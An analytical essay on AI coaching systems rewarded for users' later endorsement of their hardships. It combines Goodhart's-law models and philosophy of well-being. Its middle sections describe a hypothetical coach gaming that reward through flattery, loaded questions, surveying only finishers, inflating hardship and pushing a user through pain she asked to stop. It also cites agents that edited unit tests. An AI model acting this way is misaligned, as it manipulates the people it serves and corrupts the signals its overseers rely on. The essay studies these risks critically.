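# When AI systems are rewarded for users' endorsement of their own suffering

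## What it means for an AI to optimise endorsement of suffering

Hardship can leave people better off or only hurt them, and AI systems that coach, teach or advise people need a way to tell which. The simplest way is to ask the person afterwards whether it was worth it. Endorsement is a person's own statement that their suffering was worth it or necessary. Optimising endorsement means adjusting an AI system, through training or product decisions, so that more people make that statement. A system optimised this way may become very good at getting people to endorse their suffering without doing them the good that endorsement was meant to indicate. This concern belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want or as is good for them.

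For example, an amateur runner might sign up with an AI coach on her phone in January because she wants to finish a marathon. The coach guides her through a hard year of runs before dawn, a stress fracture in spring, and few free weekends. In December she runs the race. A week later the coach sends her one question, whether the year was worth it, and she answers that it was.

She could give that answer after either of two quite different years. The year might have made her stronger, more patient and a better judge of her own limits, in ways no gentler plan could have. Or the fracture might have come from a careless schedule when an easier one would have brought the same fitness, and she says yes because it is hard to accept that she wasted a year. Growth here means a lasting improvement in a person's abilities, character, relationships or understanding. Suffering is necessary if it contributed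 to that growth and the person could not have avoided it without losing the growth. By that definition, most of the pain was necessary in the first case and much of it was unnecessary in the second, but the coach hears the same answer in both.

### Why a designer would ask her

A designer who wants to remove only unnecessary suffering has few good alternatives. Minimising discomfort as it happens would eliminate an athlete's training altogether. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an athlete who feels intense physical discomfort in the gym along with pride at a personal record. They define well-being by how a person's life goes over the longer run for this sort of reason.

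The designer could instead write down a theory of what makes a life go well and score the runner against it, but that theory would then overrule her own view of her life. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that replaces the user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, however good the intentions behind it. The designer avoids this by asking the runner, who lived through the year and had the right to decide how to spend it.

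Cost also matters, because a one-question survey is much cheaper than following thousands of runners for years. Growth is slow, and very little of it is visible from a phone. More generally, Anderson and colleagues write that the outcomes that matter for well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful.

Published proposals already come close to the coach's question. To counter systems that please people in the moment, Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer an opt-in mode that serves long-term well-being, including a "coach" role in which the system challenges the user. They suggest training it on delayed signals such as reduced regret. The most resource-intensive version would compare whole conversations and favour those that leave people with less regret or more clarity. They also list signals that do not depend on the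 user's verdict, such as progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs, and they want explicit limits on manipulation. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and make "reflective endorsement" one of five conditions on acceptable AI behaviour, on the ground that people may later affirm what felt burdensome at the time. Endorsement is therefore a serious candidate, and a thoughtful designer who noticed the problems with optimising for comfort would arrive at something like it, even though philosophers disagree about how much authority a later verdict deserves.

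### How the score can rise without the growth

Endorsement is a proxy for growth, meaning a measurable signal that stands in for it. The problem is that the coach is rewarded for this proxy and also spends a year talking to the person who supplies it. Those conversations could inflate her opinion of the year much more easily than they could improve her race time.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes Goodhart's law as the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A signal that tracked a goal well enough can stop tracking it when a system optimises for the signal, and researchers distinguish several ways this happens. The result is often reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In the standard example, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes,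 a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners looped endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

The coach can raise endorsement by helping runners. A better training plan leaves more of them with something to be glad of, and this is what the designer intended. The problem is that other ways of raising endorsement are sometimes easier, and using them would be the coach's equivalent of looping for points.

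The coach could also choose whom to ask, and when. Suppose a hundred people start the programme, forty drop out hurt or miserable, and the coach asks only the sixty who reach the race. If fifty-four of them say yes, the endorsement rate is 90 per cent. If the coach had asked everyone and all the dropouts had said no, the rate would have been 54 per cent. Timing can also change a single person's answer. The runner may give one answer with the medal still round her neck and another the next summer, when her shin still aches. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result of their own proposal depends on the moment of evaluation, and they fix one moment for simplicity.

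The coach can also spend the year describing the fracture as the thing that made her, and by December she may see it that way whether or not it is true. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Anderson and colleagues call it a predictable result of training on approval, because when raters reward affirmation, a model drifts from comforting users into agreeing with them. The wording of the coach's question can influence her answer too. Kanwal and Tran review decades of experiments in which the framing of a question changed the preference people expressed, and conclude that asking for a preference already influences it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the probabilities are identical. The coach could ask the runner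 about her year with "Did you become someone who doesn't quit?" or "Would you put a friend through this?", and whether she endorses it may depend on which question she hears.

Gentle wording is often good design. *Designing KRIYA* (2026) studied an AI companion that helps people look back on their own wellbeing data. Participants were more willing to engage with discouraging numbers when the language was free of judgement, and some felt more comfortable with ranges than with pass-or-fail targets. The study suggests that an app's phrasing affects how people respond to disappointing results. A coach rewarded for users' endorsement would therefore have a reason to use phrasing to influence how people respond to a year that has gone badly.

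The oddest route is effort inflation, which means making a hardship harder, or describing it as harder than it was, so that the person values it more. The coach could add dawn sessions that do nothing for her fitness, or tell her that hardly anyone else could have endured what she did. Psychology experiments could test whether this would work. If it does, a measure that a designer adopted to reduce pointless suffering would reward more of it.

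An AI can take any of these routes without scheming. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the training method, which gives any system an incentive to influence the source of its reward by whatever means work. Training strengthens the behaviour that came before the user's endorsement, good advice and flattering stories alike. A toy model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) has the same loop, in which an algorithm asks for a user's preference while its own recommendations shift that preference.

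*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case similar to the runner's. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely content with what the assistant did, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request. Carroll and colleagues doubt that her final contentment settles whether the assistant was aligned with her.

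Alice's assistant steers her towards comfort and the coach steers the runner through pain, and I think the difference makes the runner's case worse.

An AI coach rewarded for endorsement is not penalised for a user's distress in April if she endorses it in December. An ordinary satisfaction score would fall while she was distressed, which would give the coach at least some incentive to ease off.

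### A reward, a metric and a rule

A company could put the runner's answer to use in three places, and the dangers differ enough to keep them apart.

The first is the training reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes responses of that kind more likely. Developers commonly fit a separate "preference model" to those judgements and use its scores as the reward. Endorsement could be used as a reward in the same way, but a single yes comes after a year and thousands of messages, and it does not reveal which of them led to it. Anderson and colleagues mention a standard way to handle such delays, which is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from a partial conversation. The coach would then be rewarded for predicted endorsement, which is one step further removed from growth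 than endorsement itself.

Companies have already trained models on users' approval. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025, and its early assessment was that this change, combined with others, may have made the model more sycophantic. The company also said that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). A thumbs-up is a much smaller judgement than a verdict on a year, since it takes a second and concerns one reply.

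The second place is the product metric. Managers can compare two versions of the coach and release the one that gets more yeses, even if the answers are never used to train the model. This is still optimisation, because people are selecting for the answer. OpenAI's tests of new models on small groups of users, for instance, measure thumbs-up rates among other things. The more familiar metric is engagement, which Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, describes as how often people like, comment on or share a post. Engagement optimisation means tuning a product to raise counts like these. Its known weakness is that a recommender system can steer people towards options that hold their attention but leave them dissatisfied. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) credits Anwar and Hardt with formalising this gap between attention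 and satisfaction.

Facebook's response to that weakness is the nearest deployed precedent for the coach's question. Since 2019 the company has asked users "Is this post worth your time?" and has used the replies to move similar posts up or down the feed. Gupta, a product director there, argued that such surveys give a fuller picture than engagement does because users mostly answer them outside their immediate reaction to a post. On its page about feed ranking, Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists the likelihood that a user will find a post worth their time among more than 100 prediction models. This shows that a large company will use "worth it" answers in a product. It is weak evidence about suffering because the question concerns a few moments of attention and the ranking system does not spend a year in conversation with the user.

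The third place is a rule that the AI applies when it decides whether to relieve someone's suffering. In April the runner writes that her shin hurts and that she wants to stop for a while. A coach with an endorsement rule estimates how likely she is to say in December that the pain was worth it, and urges her on if the likelihood is high. A developer could put this rule in writing without training the coach on endorsement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets out the values that Anthropic intends for Claude, plays a part in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour.

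Kanwal and Tran formalise a related rule. In their notation, τ is the whole course of events, including what the AI did, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T. A function D(τ; θ_T) measures how strongly the person, judging from θ_T, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The AI's behaviour is admissible only if D stays within a set tolerance. For the runner, D is low if she looks back in December and would change nothing. The rule is stricter than the coach's question in one respect, because it compares what happened with available alternatives, and a runner who knew of a gentler plan might well wish she had followed it. But she has to know of such a plan, and the coach may be her main source of information about them. Kanwal and Tran pair the rule with a limit on how far the AI may shift a person's preferences and a requirement that it not add to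 her factual errors. That requirement would rule out telling the runner that no gentler plan existed when one did.

An endorsement rule also fails differently from a reward or a metric. A bad reward changes a system's behaviour towards all its users, whereas a bad forecast under the rule leaves one person in pain that the coach could have eased when she asked for relief. The coach then has eight months to bring about the endorsement it forecast.

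### What evidence there is

No published study appears to have trained an AI system on people's endorsement of their own suffering and then checked whether those people had grown, so the case for concern rests on evidence on related questions.

Some of the relevant research is theoretical. Philosophers have asked whether being glad of a hardship shows that it was justified. Formal models can show when optimising a proxy makes it diverge from the goal, but not how often real systems meet those conditions. Psychologists have studied people without any AI involved. They have examined whether the growth people report after a hardship matches the change between assessments made before and after it, whether effort makes people value a result more, and how people are affected by telling their lives as stories in which bad leads to good. These studies bear on how far the runner's endorsement can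 be trusted before any coach tries to influence it.

The evidence about AI itself mostly concerns quick approval. Williams and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up signals from simulated users and found that the models learned to single out exploitable users, even when these were only 2 per cent of the population. Sharma and colleagues found that real conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. Other evidence comes from experiments in which people talked with flattering chatbots, and from reported cases of harm. All of this bears on whether users can approve of something that is against their interests. But a thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation is very different from a considered answer a week after a marathon, because the delay could help the runner see the year more clearly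 or give the coach longer to shape how she sees it.

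## Philosophical arguments: does later endorsement show that suffering was necessary?

If the runner's endorsement in December is sincere and she has thought about it for a week, it could matter in two ways. On the evidential reading, her endorsement is a sign that the year did her good. The good itself is something else, such as her fitness or her patience, and she can be wrong about it. On the constitutive reading, her endorsement is part of what makes the year good for her, much as enjoying a meal is part of what makes it good for the person eating it.

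A coach rewarded for users' endorsement of their suffering has more to exploit if endorsement is evidence of growth than if it is itself part of a good life. In the first case, a coach that elicits endorsement without any growth has corrupted the evidence. In the second, a coach that brings more people to affirm their hardships has to that extent improved their lives, and the worry about flattering stories and loaded questions loses much of its force.

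### Gladness as evidence

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will be glad to have done. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman had to choose one evening between working on a paper and going to a movie. She knew that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. Harman (2009) defends that inference in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, on the grounds that working was the better choice, which explains both why she should work and why she would be glad of it. Her gladness would indicate the right choice but not make it right. She calls this expected gladness a defeasible reason, meaning one that other facts can cancel.

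The strength of the runner's yes as evidence depends on how much more likely she is to say yes if her pain was necessary than if it wasn't. If half of all runners needed their pain and half suffered because of a careless schedule, and 90 per cent of the first group say yes compared with 45 per cent of the second, then a yes raises the chance that her pain was necessary from 50 to 67 per cent. If the coach learns to get a yes from 90 per cent of the carelessly trained runners too, the chance stays at 50 per cent and the designer learns nothing from her answer.

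Harman lists several facts that cancel the evidence later gladness provides, including that the gladness is unreasonable or that it rests on misleading evidence. She imagines knowing in advance that she would return from an expedition wrongly convinced that she had made an important discovery. She would then have no reason to go. A runner is in a similar position, but doesn't know it, when her coach tells her that her fracture made her resilient and it only made her miss six weeks of training.

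Harman's more surprising claim is that gladness can be reasonable and well informed and still be a poor guide. A girl who has a child at fourteen will love that child and will not wish she had waited, even if she can see that waiting would have made her life go much better. Her love makes this preference reasonable, but she had no such love before conceiving, so the later preference did not give her a reason then. Harman makes the same argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, though she admits that her premise that they should prefer to cure the deafness is controversial. She rejects "Reflection for Desires", which is roughly the principle that you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect to prefer it later, and that later preference will be reasonable and you will be no worse placed to judge.

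Harman extends the point to hardship. A person can reasonably prefer that a terrible, life-changing experience happened, even if it would have been unreasonable to want it beforehand, because their character and history have since changed. The runner may be unable to identify with the person she would have been without the fracture, and Harman counts this as one of the facts that cancel the evidence.

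Conclusions drawn from examples about loved children may not apply to marathons. Philip Pettit raised a similar worry with Harman, who answered that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a restricted version. That answer seems hasty, since a narrower principle could have support of its own. But the coach's designer would need a principle that holds for people whom hardship has changed, and it is hardest to find one that holds for them.

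Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) offers a less flattering explanation of gladness. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that adjust, without the person noticing, to what she can have. He contrasted them with desires that people deliberately shape, as the Stoics recommended. The runner's hard year is entirely out of reach because it is in the past, and "it was worth it" may simply be the most comfortable thing to believe about it. Elster thought that a merely adaptive preference should reverse when better options open up, whereas one that came from learning should last. One could therefore ask the runner whether she would choose the same schedule again if a gentler one were available. If she said no, that would not prove much, because she already has whatever the hard year gave her.

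This diagnosis is easy to abuse. Harman cites Elizabeth Barnes, who criticised explaining away deaf people's satisfaction with their lives as sour grapes. Harman's own argument avoids this insult because she accepts that their satisfaction is sound and denies only that it shows that deafness is no worse than hearing. Similarly, a designer can doubt that the runner's pain was necessary without accusing her of fooling herself.

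### Glad that it happened, though it was not necessary

*The View From Here* (2014), a review of R. Jay Wallace's book of the same name, opens with a criminal who later says that prison was the best thing that ever happened to him. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) argues that such people cannot regret what they did. On his account, to regret something fully is to prefer, in a way that resembles an intention, that it had gone otherwise. To affirm it is to have the opposite preference, and nobody can sustain both towards the same thing. Wallace argues that people's attachments to those they love, and to the projects that give their lives meaning, commit them to affirming whatever was necessary for the person or project to exist. He calls this the "affirmation dynamic". For example, a young mother's love for her child commits her to affirming her decision to conceive, but it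 does not justify the decision after the fact.

The dynamic also extends beyond a person's own choices. People attached to expensive pursuits must affirm the unjust social conditions that made those pursuits possible, and for all anyone knows, people who love someone must affirm the historical atrocities without which that person would never have been born. Wallace accepts this conclusion, which he calls a modest form of nihilism. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, called its conclusions radical. These conclusions make it very hard to treat affirmation as justification, since anyone who did so would also have to call the atrocities justified.

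One can resist the dynamic much earlier. Harman notes that a parent may love a child and still wish the child had been spared a terrible ordeal, even one that helped form her character. If so, the runner can value her patience and still wish she had never had the fracture. Wallace and Harman differ over how much a person must affirm, but both hold that a decision can be wrong even if the person who made it is now glad of it.

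Wallace's kind of necessity also differs from the kind that matters to the coach. If the runner met her husband in the physiotherapist's waiting room, the fracture was a necessary part of the history that led to her marriage, and she may be unable to regret it. But she didn't need the fracture in order to grow if a gentler plan would have made her as fit and as patient.

Gladness and necessity involve different comparisons. Harman defines being glad of something as preferring it to what would have happened otherwise, which for the runner is probably a year without a marathon. Necessity requires a comparison with every available route to the same growth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the growth was worth 10 to her and the suffering took away 6, so the year left her 4 better off than never training. A gentler plan that produced the same growth but took away only 3 would have left her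 7 better off. She is therefore right to be glad, although half of her suffering was unnecessary.

Suffering can also be necessary without being worth it, as when the only route to growth with a value of 2 involves suffering with a value of -6. Whether suffering was worth it and whether it was necessary are therefore separate questions, and the coach asks her only the first. Asking her the second would not help much, because she would have to judge training plans she never tried, and a sports physician might know more about those.

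### Affirmation as part of the good

The best case for the constitutive reading starts from the fact that the life is the runner's own. The philosopher L. W. Sumner holds that a person's welfare is how well their life is going for them. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (Sumner, 1992), he writes that his life goes well for him when he can "endorse or affirm it" in terms of his own priorities. If the runner knows all the facts and affirms her year, an observer who insists that it was bad for her seems to be applying someone else's standards.

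A defender can add that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A fracture may hurt a runner just as much whether or not it leads her to become a physiotherapist, but it becomes part of something she values only if it does. On this view, she helps decide the fracture's purpose through what she does afterwards, and there may be no further fact for her to be wrong about when she endorses it.

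Sumner does not accept just any affirmation, however. He discusses Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. People who discover that an achievement or someone's affection was a deception tend to feel hurt and angry, and Sumner concludes that they cared about how things were as well as how things seemed. He suggests that enjoyment needs a real object, so a person can enjoy a game of tennis only by actually playing it. If affirmation works the same way, a runner who is glad of her new patience must actually have become patient. Her gladness could then be mistaken, because a coach could produce it without making her more patient.

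Sumner turned this into a full theory in his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, which Petersen (2008) quotes and criticises in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* The theory places two conditions on an endorsement:

- It must be informed, so it must not rest on false beliefs about the parts of her life that matter to her. A person is well enough informed when nothing more she could learn would change her verdict.
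- It must be autonomous, which rules out endorsements that come from coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. One of Sumner's examples is a hopeless beggar who reports being satisfied because his circumstances have lowered his standards.

Within those limits, Sumner gives the person the final say. He considers a businessman who learns that his family and colleagues deceived him for years. The man may decide that his life in those years was a farce, or that it was great anyway, and Sumner thinks neither answer is wrong. By the same standard, if the runner would withdraw her endorsement on learning that an easier schedule would have made her just as fit, the endorsement never had authority. If she would still stand by it, that is up to her.

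Petersen finds it unclear which of a person's informed later verdicts should count, which is a problem if the runner says yes in December and no in July. He also describes a stranger who points a toy gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. You were terrified only because you believed the gun was real, so on Petersen's interpretation the theory implies that you suffered no loss of welfare. The same would apply to a runner who spent weeks in despair because her coach had wrongly told her that the fracture would never heal. Both conclusions are hard to believe. A defender could apply the information condition only to favourable verdicts, but would then have to explain why false beliefs discredit happiness but not misery.

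Even without these problems, the constitutive reading covers only half of what the coach's designer wanted to know. The runner's affirmation may help make the year worth it for her, but whether the pain was unavoidable depends on bones and training loads, not on what she later affirms.

### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices that change the person who makes them. According to the encyclopedia OECS, an experience is epistemically transformative if someone learns from it what a thing is like, as with a first taste of durian, and personally transformative if it radically changes their core preferences, values or priorities. Becoming a parent is the standard example. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires and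 say it is the best thing ever, but they are judging it by the tastes they have as vampires.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, a chapter of her book on the subject, Paul considers deciding by impersonal facts about how people in general respond to such experiences. She finds this unsatisfying because the choice is about what living that life would be like for the person choosing. An endorsement rate of 90 per cent is such a fact. In January the runner could learn from it how people feel about the programme once it has changed them, but it has not yet changed her. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, Paul's argument deliberately leaves aside moral reasons and objective values. Someone can refuse to become a vampire because it is wrong, and the runner can refuse a schedule that breaks bones because broken bones are bad for her, whatever she might come to think of them.

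The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has faced this problem in policy. He and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people while leaving every option open, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, defends this test and sorts the cases. Some are easy because the person wanted the change beforehand and approves of it afterwards. For example, a smoker who has been trying to quit sees graphic warnings on the packet, stops, and is glad. Such cases may be common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, 70 per cent said they did. Plenty of coaching is like this. If a runner wants to train at dawn but keeps staying in bed, her thanks for being pushed deserve real weight.

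In the harder cases, the nudge creates the approval. Sunstein describes a seriously ill man who is unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he would lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he would lose by going ahead. Either way, he will think himself better off. As a sinister example, Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero loves Big Brother.

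He replies that approval remains relevant because it excludes nudges that people dislike afterwards. When several nudges would leave people content, he thinks someone has to look at their welfare directly. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) similarly call the test indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. So even for one of the test's inventors, later approval can rule options out but can't pick the best one, whereas the coach's designer had hoped to use it for both.

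Pettigrew (2023) shows in *Nudging for changing selves* that asking people beforehand as well as afterwards isn't enough to fix the test of later endorsement. He points out that Sunstein's test applies Harman's "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning to another person, as does a coach's rule of urging the runner on in April because she will probably say yes in December. In his counterexample, someone considering adoption values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, she would value them at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so adopting passes the double test, but it would leave her with a life she hardly values. The runner might likewise prefer racing to quitting in both January and December, yet by December think little of either life.

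Pettigrew's solution is to average a person's values over her earlier and later selves. If the earlier self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying childless, so the nudge is illegitimate. In his other main example, someone who initially values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12 becomes a happy parent and comes to value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than the 12 for childlessness, so the government may nudge.

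With those weights, any later value above 24 would have been enough. An adviser that can raise someone's later enthusiasm can therefore raise the average. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. The coach's case would need a similar exclusion for values that an adviser instilled because it stood to gain from them.

### When the coach that gains from the yes also caused it

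Sumner's autonomy condition seems to provide that exclusion. A coach rewarded for her endorsement has spent a year shaping the standards she judges by, which is at least close to indoctrination. If so, her answer has no special authority under Sumner's theory, the best-known constitutive theory.

A defender of the constitutive reading can reasonably reply that everyone's standards are shaped by other people, who often have something to gain. Parents and teachers shape the values by which children later approve of their upbringing, and they often benefit from that approval. A human running coach also earns a living from satisfied clients. If influence by an interested party invalidated an endorsement, hardly anyone could endorse anything. On this view, the runner should be told that the AI coach was rewarded for her endorsement, that it kept describing the fracture as a turning point, and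 that an easier schedule was available. If she still endorses the year, it would be arrogant to overrule her.

The reply is right that a belief is not discredited just because it has a cause. But it treats the answer she would give after full disclosure as authoritative, rather than the answer the coach collects. The coach is rewarded for the answer it collects, so it can still exploit the difference between the two.

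Disclosure may also come too late to help. Sumner argues that the beggar lacks autonomy, and more information would not give it to him. Pettigrew suggests asking people whether they are glad they were nudged, as well as whether they are glad of the choice. This would detect a runner who resents the coach's methods but miss one whom the coach had taught to admire them.

A further difficulty does not depend on autonomy. A coach that is good enough at producing affirmation could also have produced it after a gentle year. Both years would then contain the affirmation, but the hard year would contain more pain. So even if affirmation helps make a year good, it gives no reason to prefer the hard year.

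The defender could answer that people affirm hard years more strongly. Whether they do is a question for psychologists, but Harman has an example that counts against using strength as the measure. A mother of four who is barely coping knows that a fifth child would leave her whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad because she will love it, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad to have been prudent, so the worse decision leads to the stronger gladness.

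### Can later endorsement license earlier suffering?

On a stricter view, later endorsement cannot justify earlier suffering. Anyone who imposes or prolongs pain must justify it by what they knew, and what the sufferer had agreed to, at the time. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her refusal wrongs her, even if she sincerely thanks him a year later and her thanks show that the operation went well.

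Children are the obvious difficulty for this view. Parents hold down a screaming toddler for a vaccination and expect the child to be grateful one day. A defender of the strict view can answer that protection from disease justifies the needle, and would justify it even if the child grew up resentful. The expected gratitude is at most evidence about the child's interests. This answer seems correct, and it gives endorsement the same evidential role that Harman does.

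The strict view would go too far if it stopped people from using expected gladness in their own decisions. The runner may tell herself at five in the morning that she will be glad she got up, which is the same good reasoning that kept Harman at her desk. But when she asks to stop in April and the coach urges her on, the coach is using a forecast of her gladness against her request.

She could have given permission in advance by asking the coach in January to push her through low moments, much as Alice, in the example from Carroll and colleagues, asked her assistant to refuse later requests for junk food. That permission would cover only what she understood in January, which probably included sore legs and early mornings but not training on a fracture. If the coach kept her running on a fracture, her endorsement in December would not mean that she had agreed to it in January.

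## Formal models: how optimisation separates endorsement from growth

The philosophical arguments show that the runner's sincere yes can be weak evidence that she needed her pain, but not how much weaker that evidence gets once a developer trains the coach to get that answer. Formal models can show this under stated assumptions, because they represent endorsement as a number that an optimiser increases and let us work out what happens to growth. None of the models in this literature is about suffering. Most concern an unspecified goal and an unspecified measure of it, so they apply to the coach only as far as growth and endorsement resemble that goal and measure.

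### A hundred hardships

Some invented numbers show the basic effect. Suppose 100 people each go through a hardship with the coach. For 30 of them the hardship brings growth that nothing gentler would have brought, and the other 70 only suffer. Before anyone optimises for endorsement, 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second say it was worth it. That makes 24 endorsements from people who grew and 28 from people who didn't, so 46 per cent of the endorsements are true.

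The developer then trains the coach on endorsement, and the coach gets better at persuading people. The endorsement rate rises to 95 per cent among people who grew and 90 per cent among people who didn't. On average, that gives 28.5 true endorsements and 63 false ones, so only 31 per cent of endorsements are true. Someone who ignored the answers and assumed that every hardship had brought growth would have been right 30 per cent of the time.

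The drop is explained by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of endorsement among people who grew divided by the rate among people who didn't. Optimisation lowers this ratio from 80/40, or 2.0, to 95/90, or about 1.06. An endorsement multiplies the odds of growth by the ratio. The odds start at 30 to 70, and a ratio of 2.0 raises them to 60 to 70, a probability of 46 per cent. A ratio of 1.06 raises them only to about 32 to 70, or 31 per cent. The ratio fell because the coach increased endorsement much more among people who didn't grow than among people who did.

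If the company counts every unendorsed hardship as unnecessary, its count of unnecessary suffering falls from 48 cases to 8.5, even though growth stays at 30 cases and 70 people still suffer for nothing. The mistake does more damage if the company acts on the count. Removing every unendorsed hardship at the start would have spared 42 of those 70 people, but it would also have removed 6 hardships that did some good. After optimisation, the same policy spares 7 and leaves 63 to suffer.

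At the original rates, endorsement could not exceed 80 per cent even if every hardship brought growth. A rate of 91.5 per cent therefore means that people have changed how they answer, which should worry the designer.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure under the law and notes that they often occur together.

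Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the company tries 50 training plans and keeps the one with the highest endorsement score. That plan is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, perhaps because its runners were easily pleased or had good weather on race day. In the simplest model, endorsement equals growth plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as growth does, a plan that scores 10 points above average on endorsement will on average be only 5 points above on growth. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. It is also the mildest failure, since the chosen plan still does more good than one picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can adjust a high score down for probable luck.

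In extremal failure, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way. The coach's designer might have learned from ordinary programmes of up to five hard sessions a week that harder training brought both more growth and warmer endorsements. The coach then finds that ten sessions bring even warmer endorsements. But bodies may break down at that load instead of adapting, and the designer had no data on anyone who had trained that much.

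*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. If a company rewards an AI coach for predicted endorsement, the coach may produce conversations that the predictor rates very highly only because nothing like them appeared in its training data.

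Causal failure requires someone to intervene in the process that produces the score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions:

- In metric manipulation, the optimiser sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. The coach might record "I suppose so" as a yes.
- An intermediary intervention acts on a step between the goal and the measure. Growth normally leads the runner to believe that she has grown, and this belief leads her to say yes. If the coach supplies the belief itself, her answer no longer depends on whether she grew.
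- A shared-cause intervention acts on something that affects both. Confidence might help people grow and also make them look back kindly on a hard year. A coach that made everyone as confident as possible might do some good, but their answers would reveal less about who had grown.

The 100 hardships are a case of causal failure. If the company had only selected among plans, the rates of 80 and 40 per cent would have stayed the same, and the designer could have corrected for them. But the coach changed the rates, so a designer who still assumes that 46 per cent of endorsements are true will infer about 42 cases of growth from 91.5 endorsements, when there are 28.5.

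The fourth kind, adversarial failure, involves a second agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. The best-known example is the cobra effect. In the story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. Effort inflation would work the same way, with hardships produced for the sake of the reward.

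*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that its experiments probably do not capture adversarial failure, because the models in them were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and that its results might not hold for stronger models. Four years later, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cited reports of such manipulation, in which AI agents modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

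*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticises two of the four categories, objecting that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure hardly resembles what Goodhart's law was originally about. The first objection seems fair in the coach's case. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal failure. For the designer, it matters more whether the coach changes people's answers or the company only selects among them.

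### When more optimisation does harm

In the 100 hardships, optimisation neither increased nor reduced growth. Whether further optimisation does harm depends on how the proxy's errors behave at the extremes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. It models optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold. M therefore has to measure how strongly the runner endorses her year, because a yes-or-no answer cannot keep rising.

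They define four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the proxy becomes uninformative at the top of the range, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

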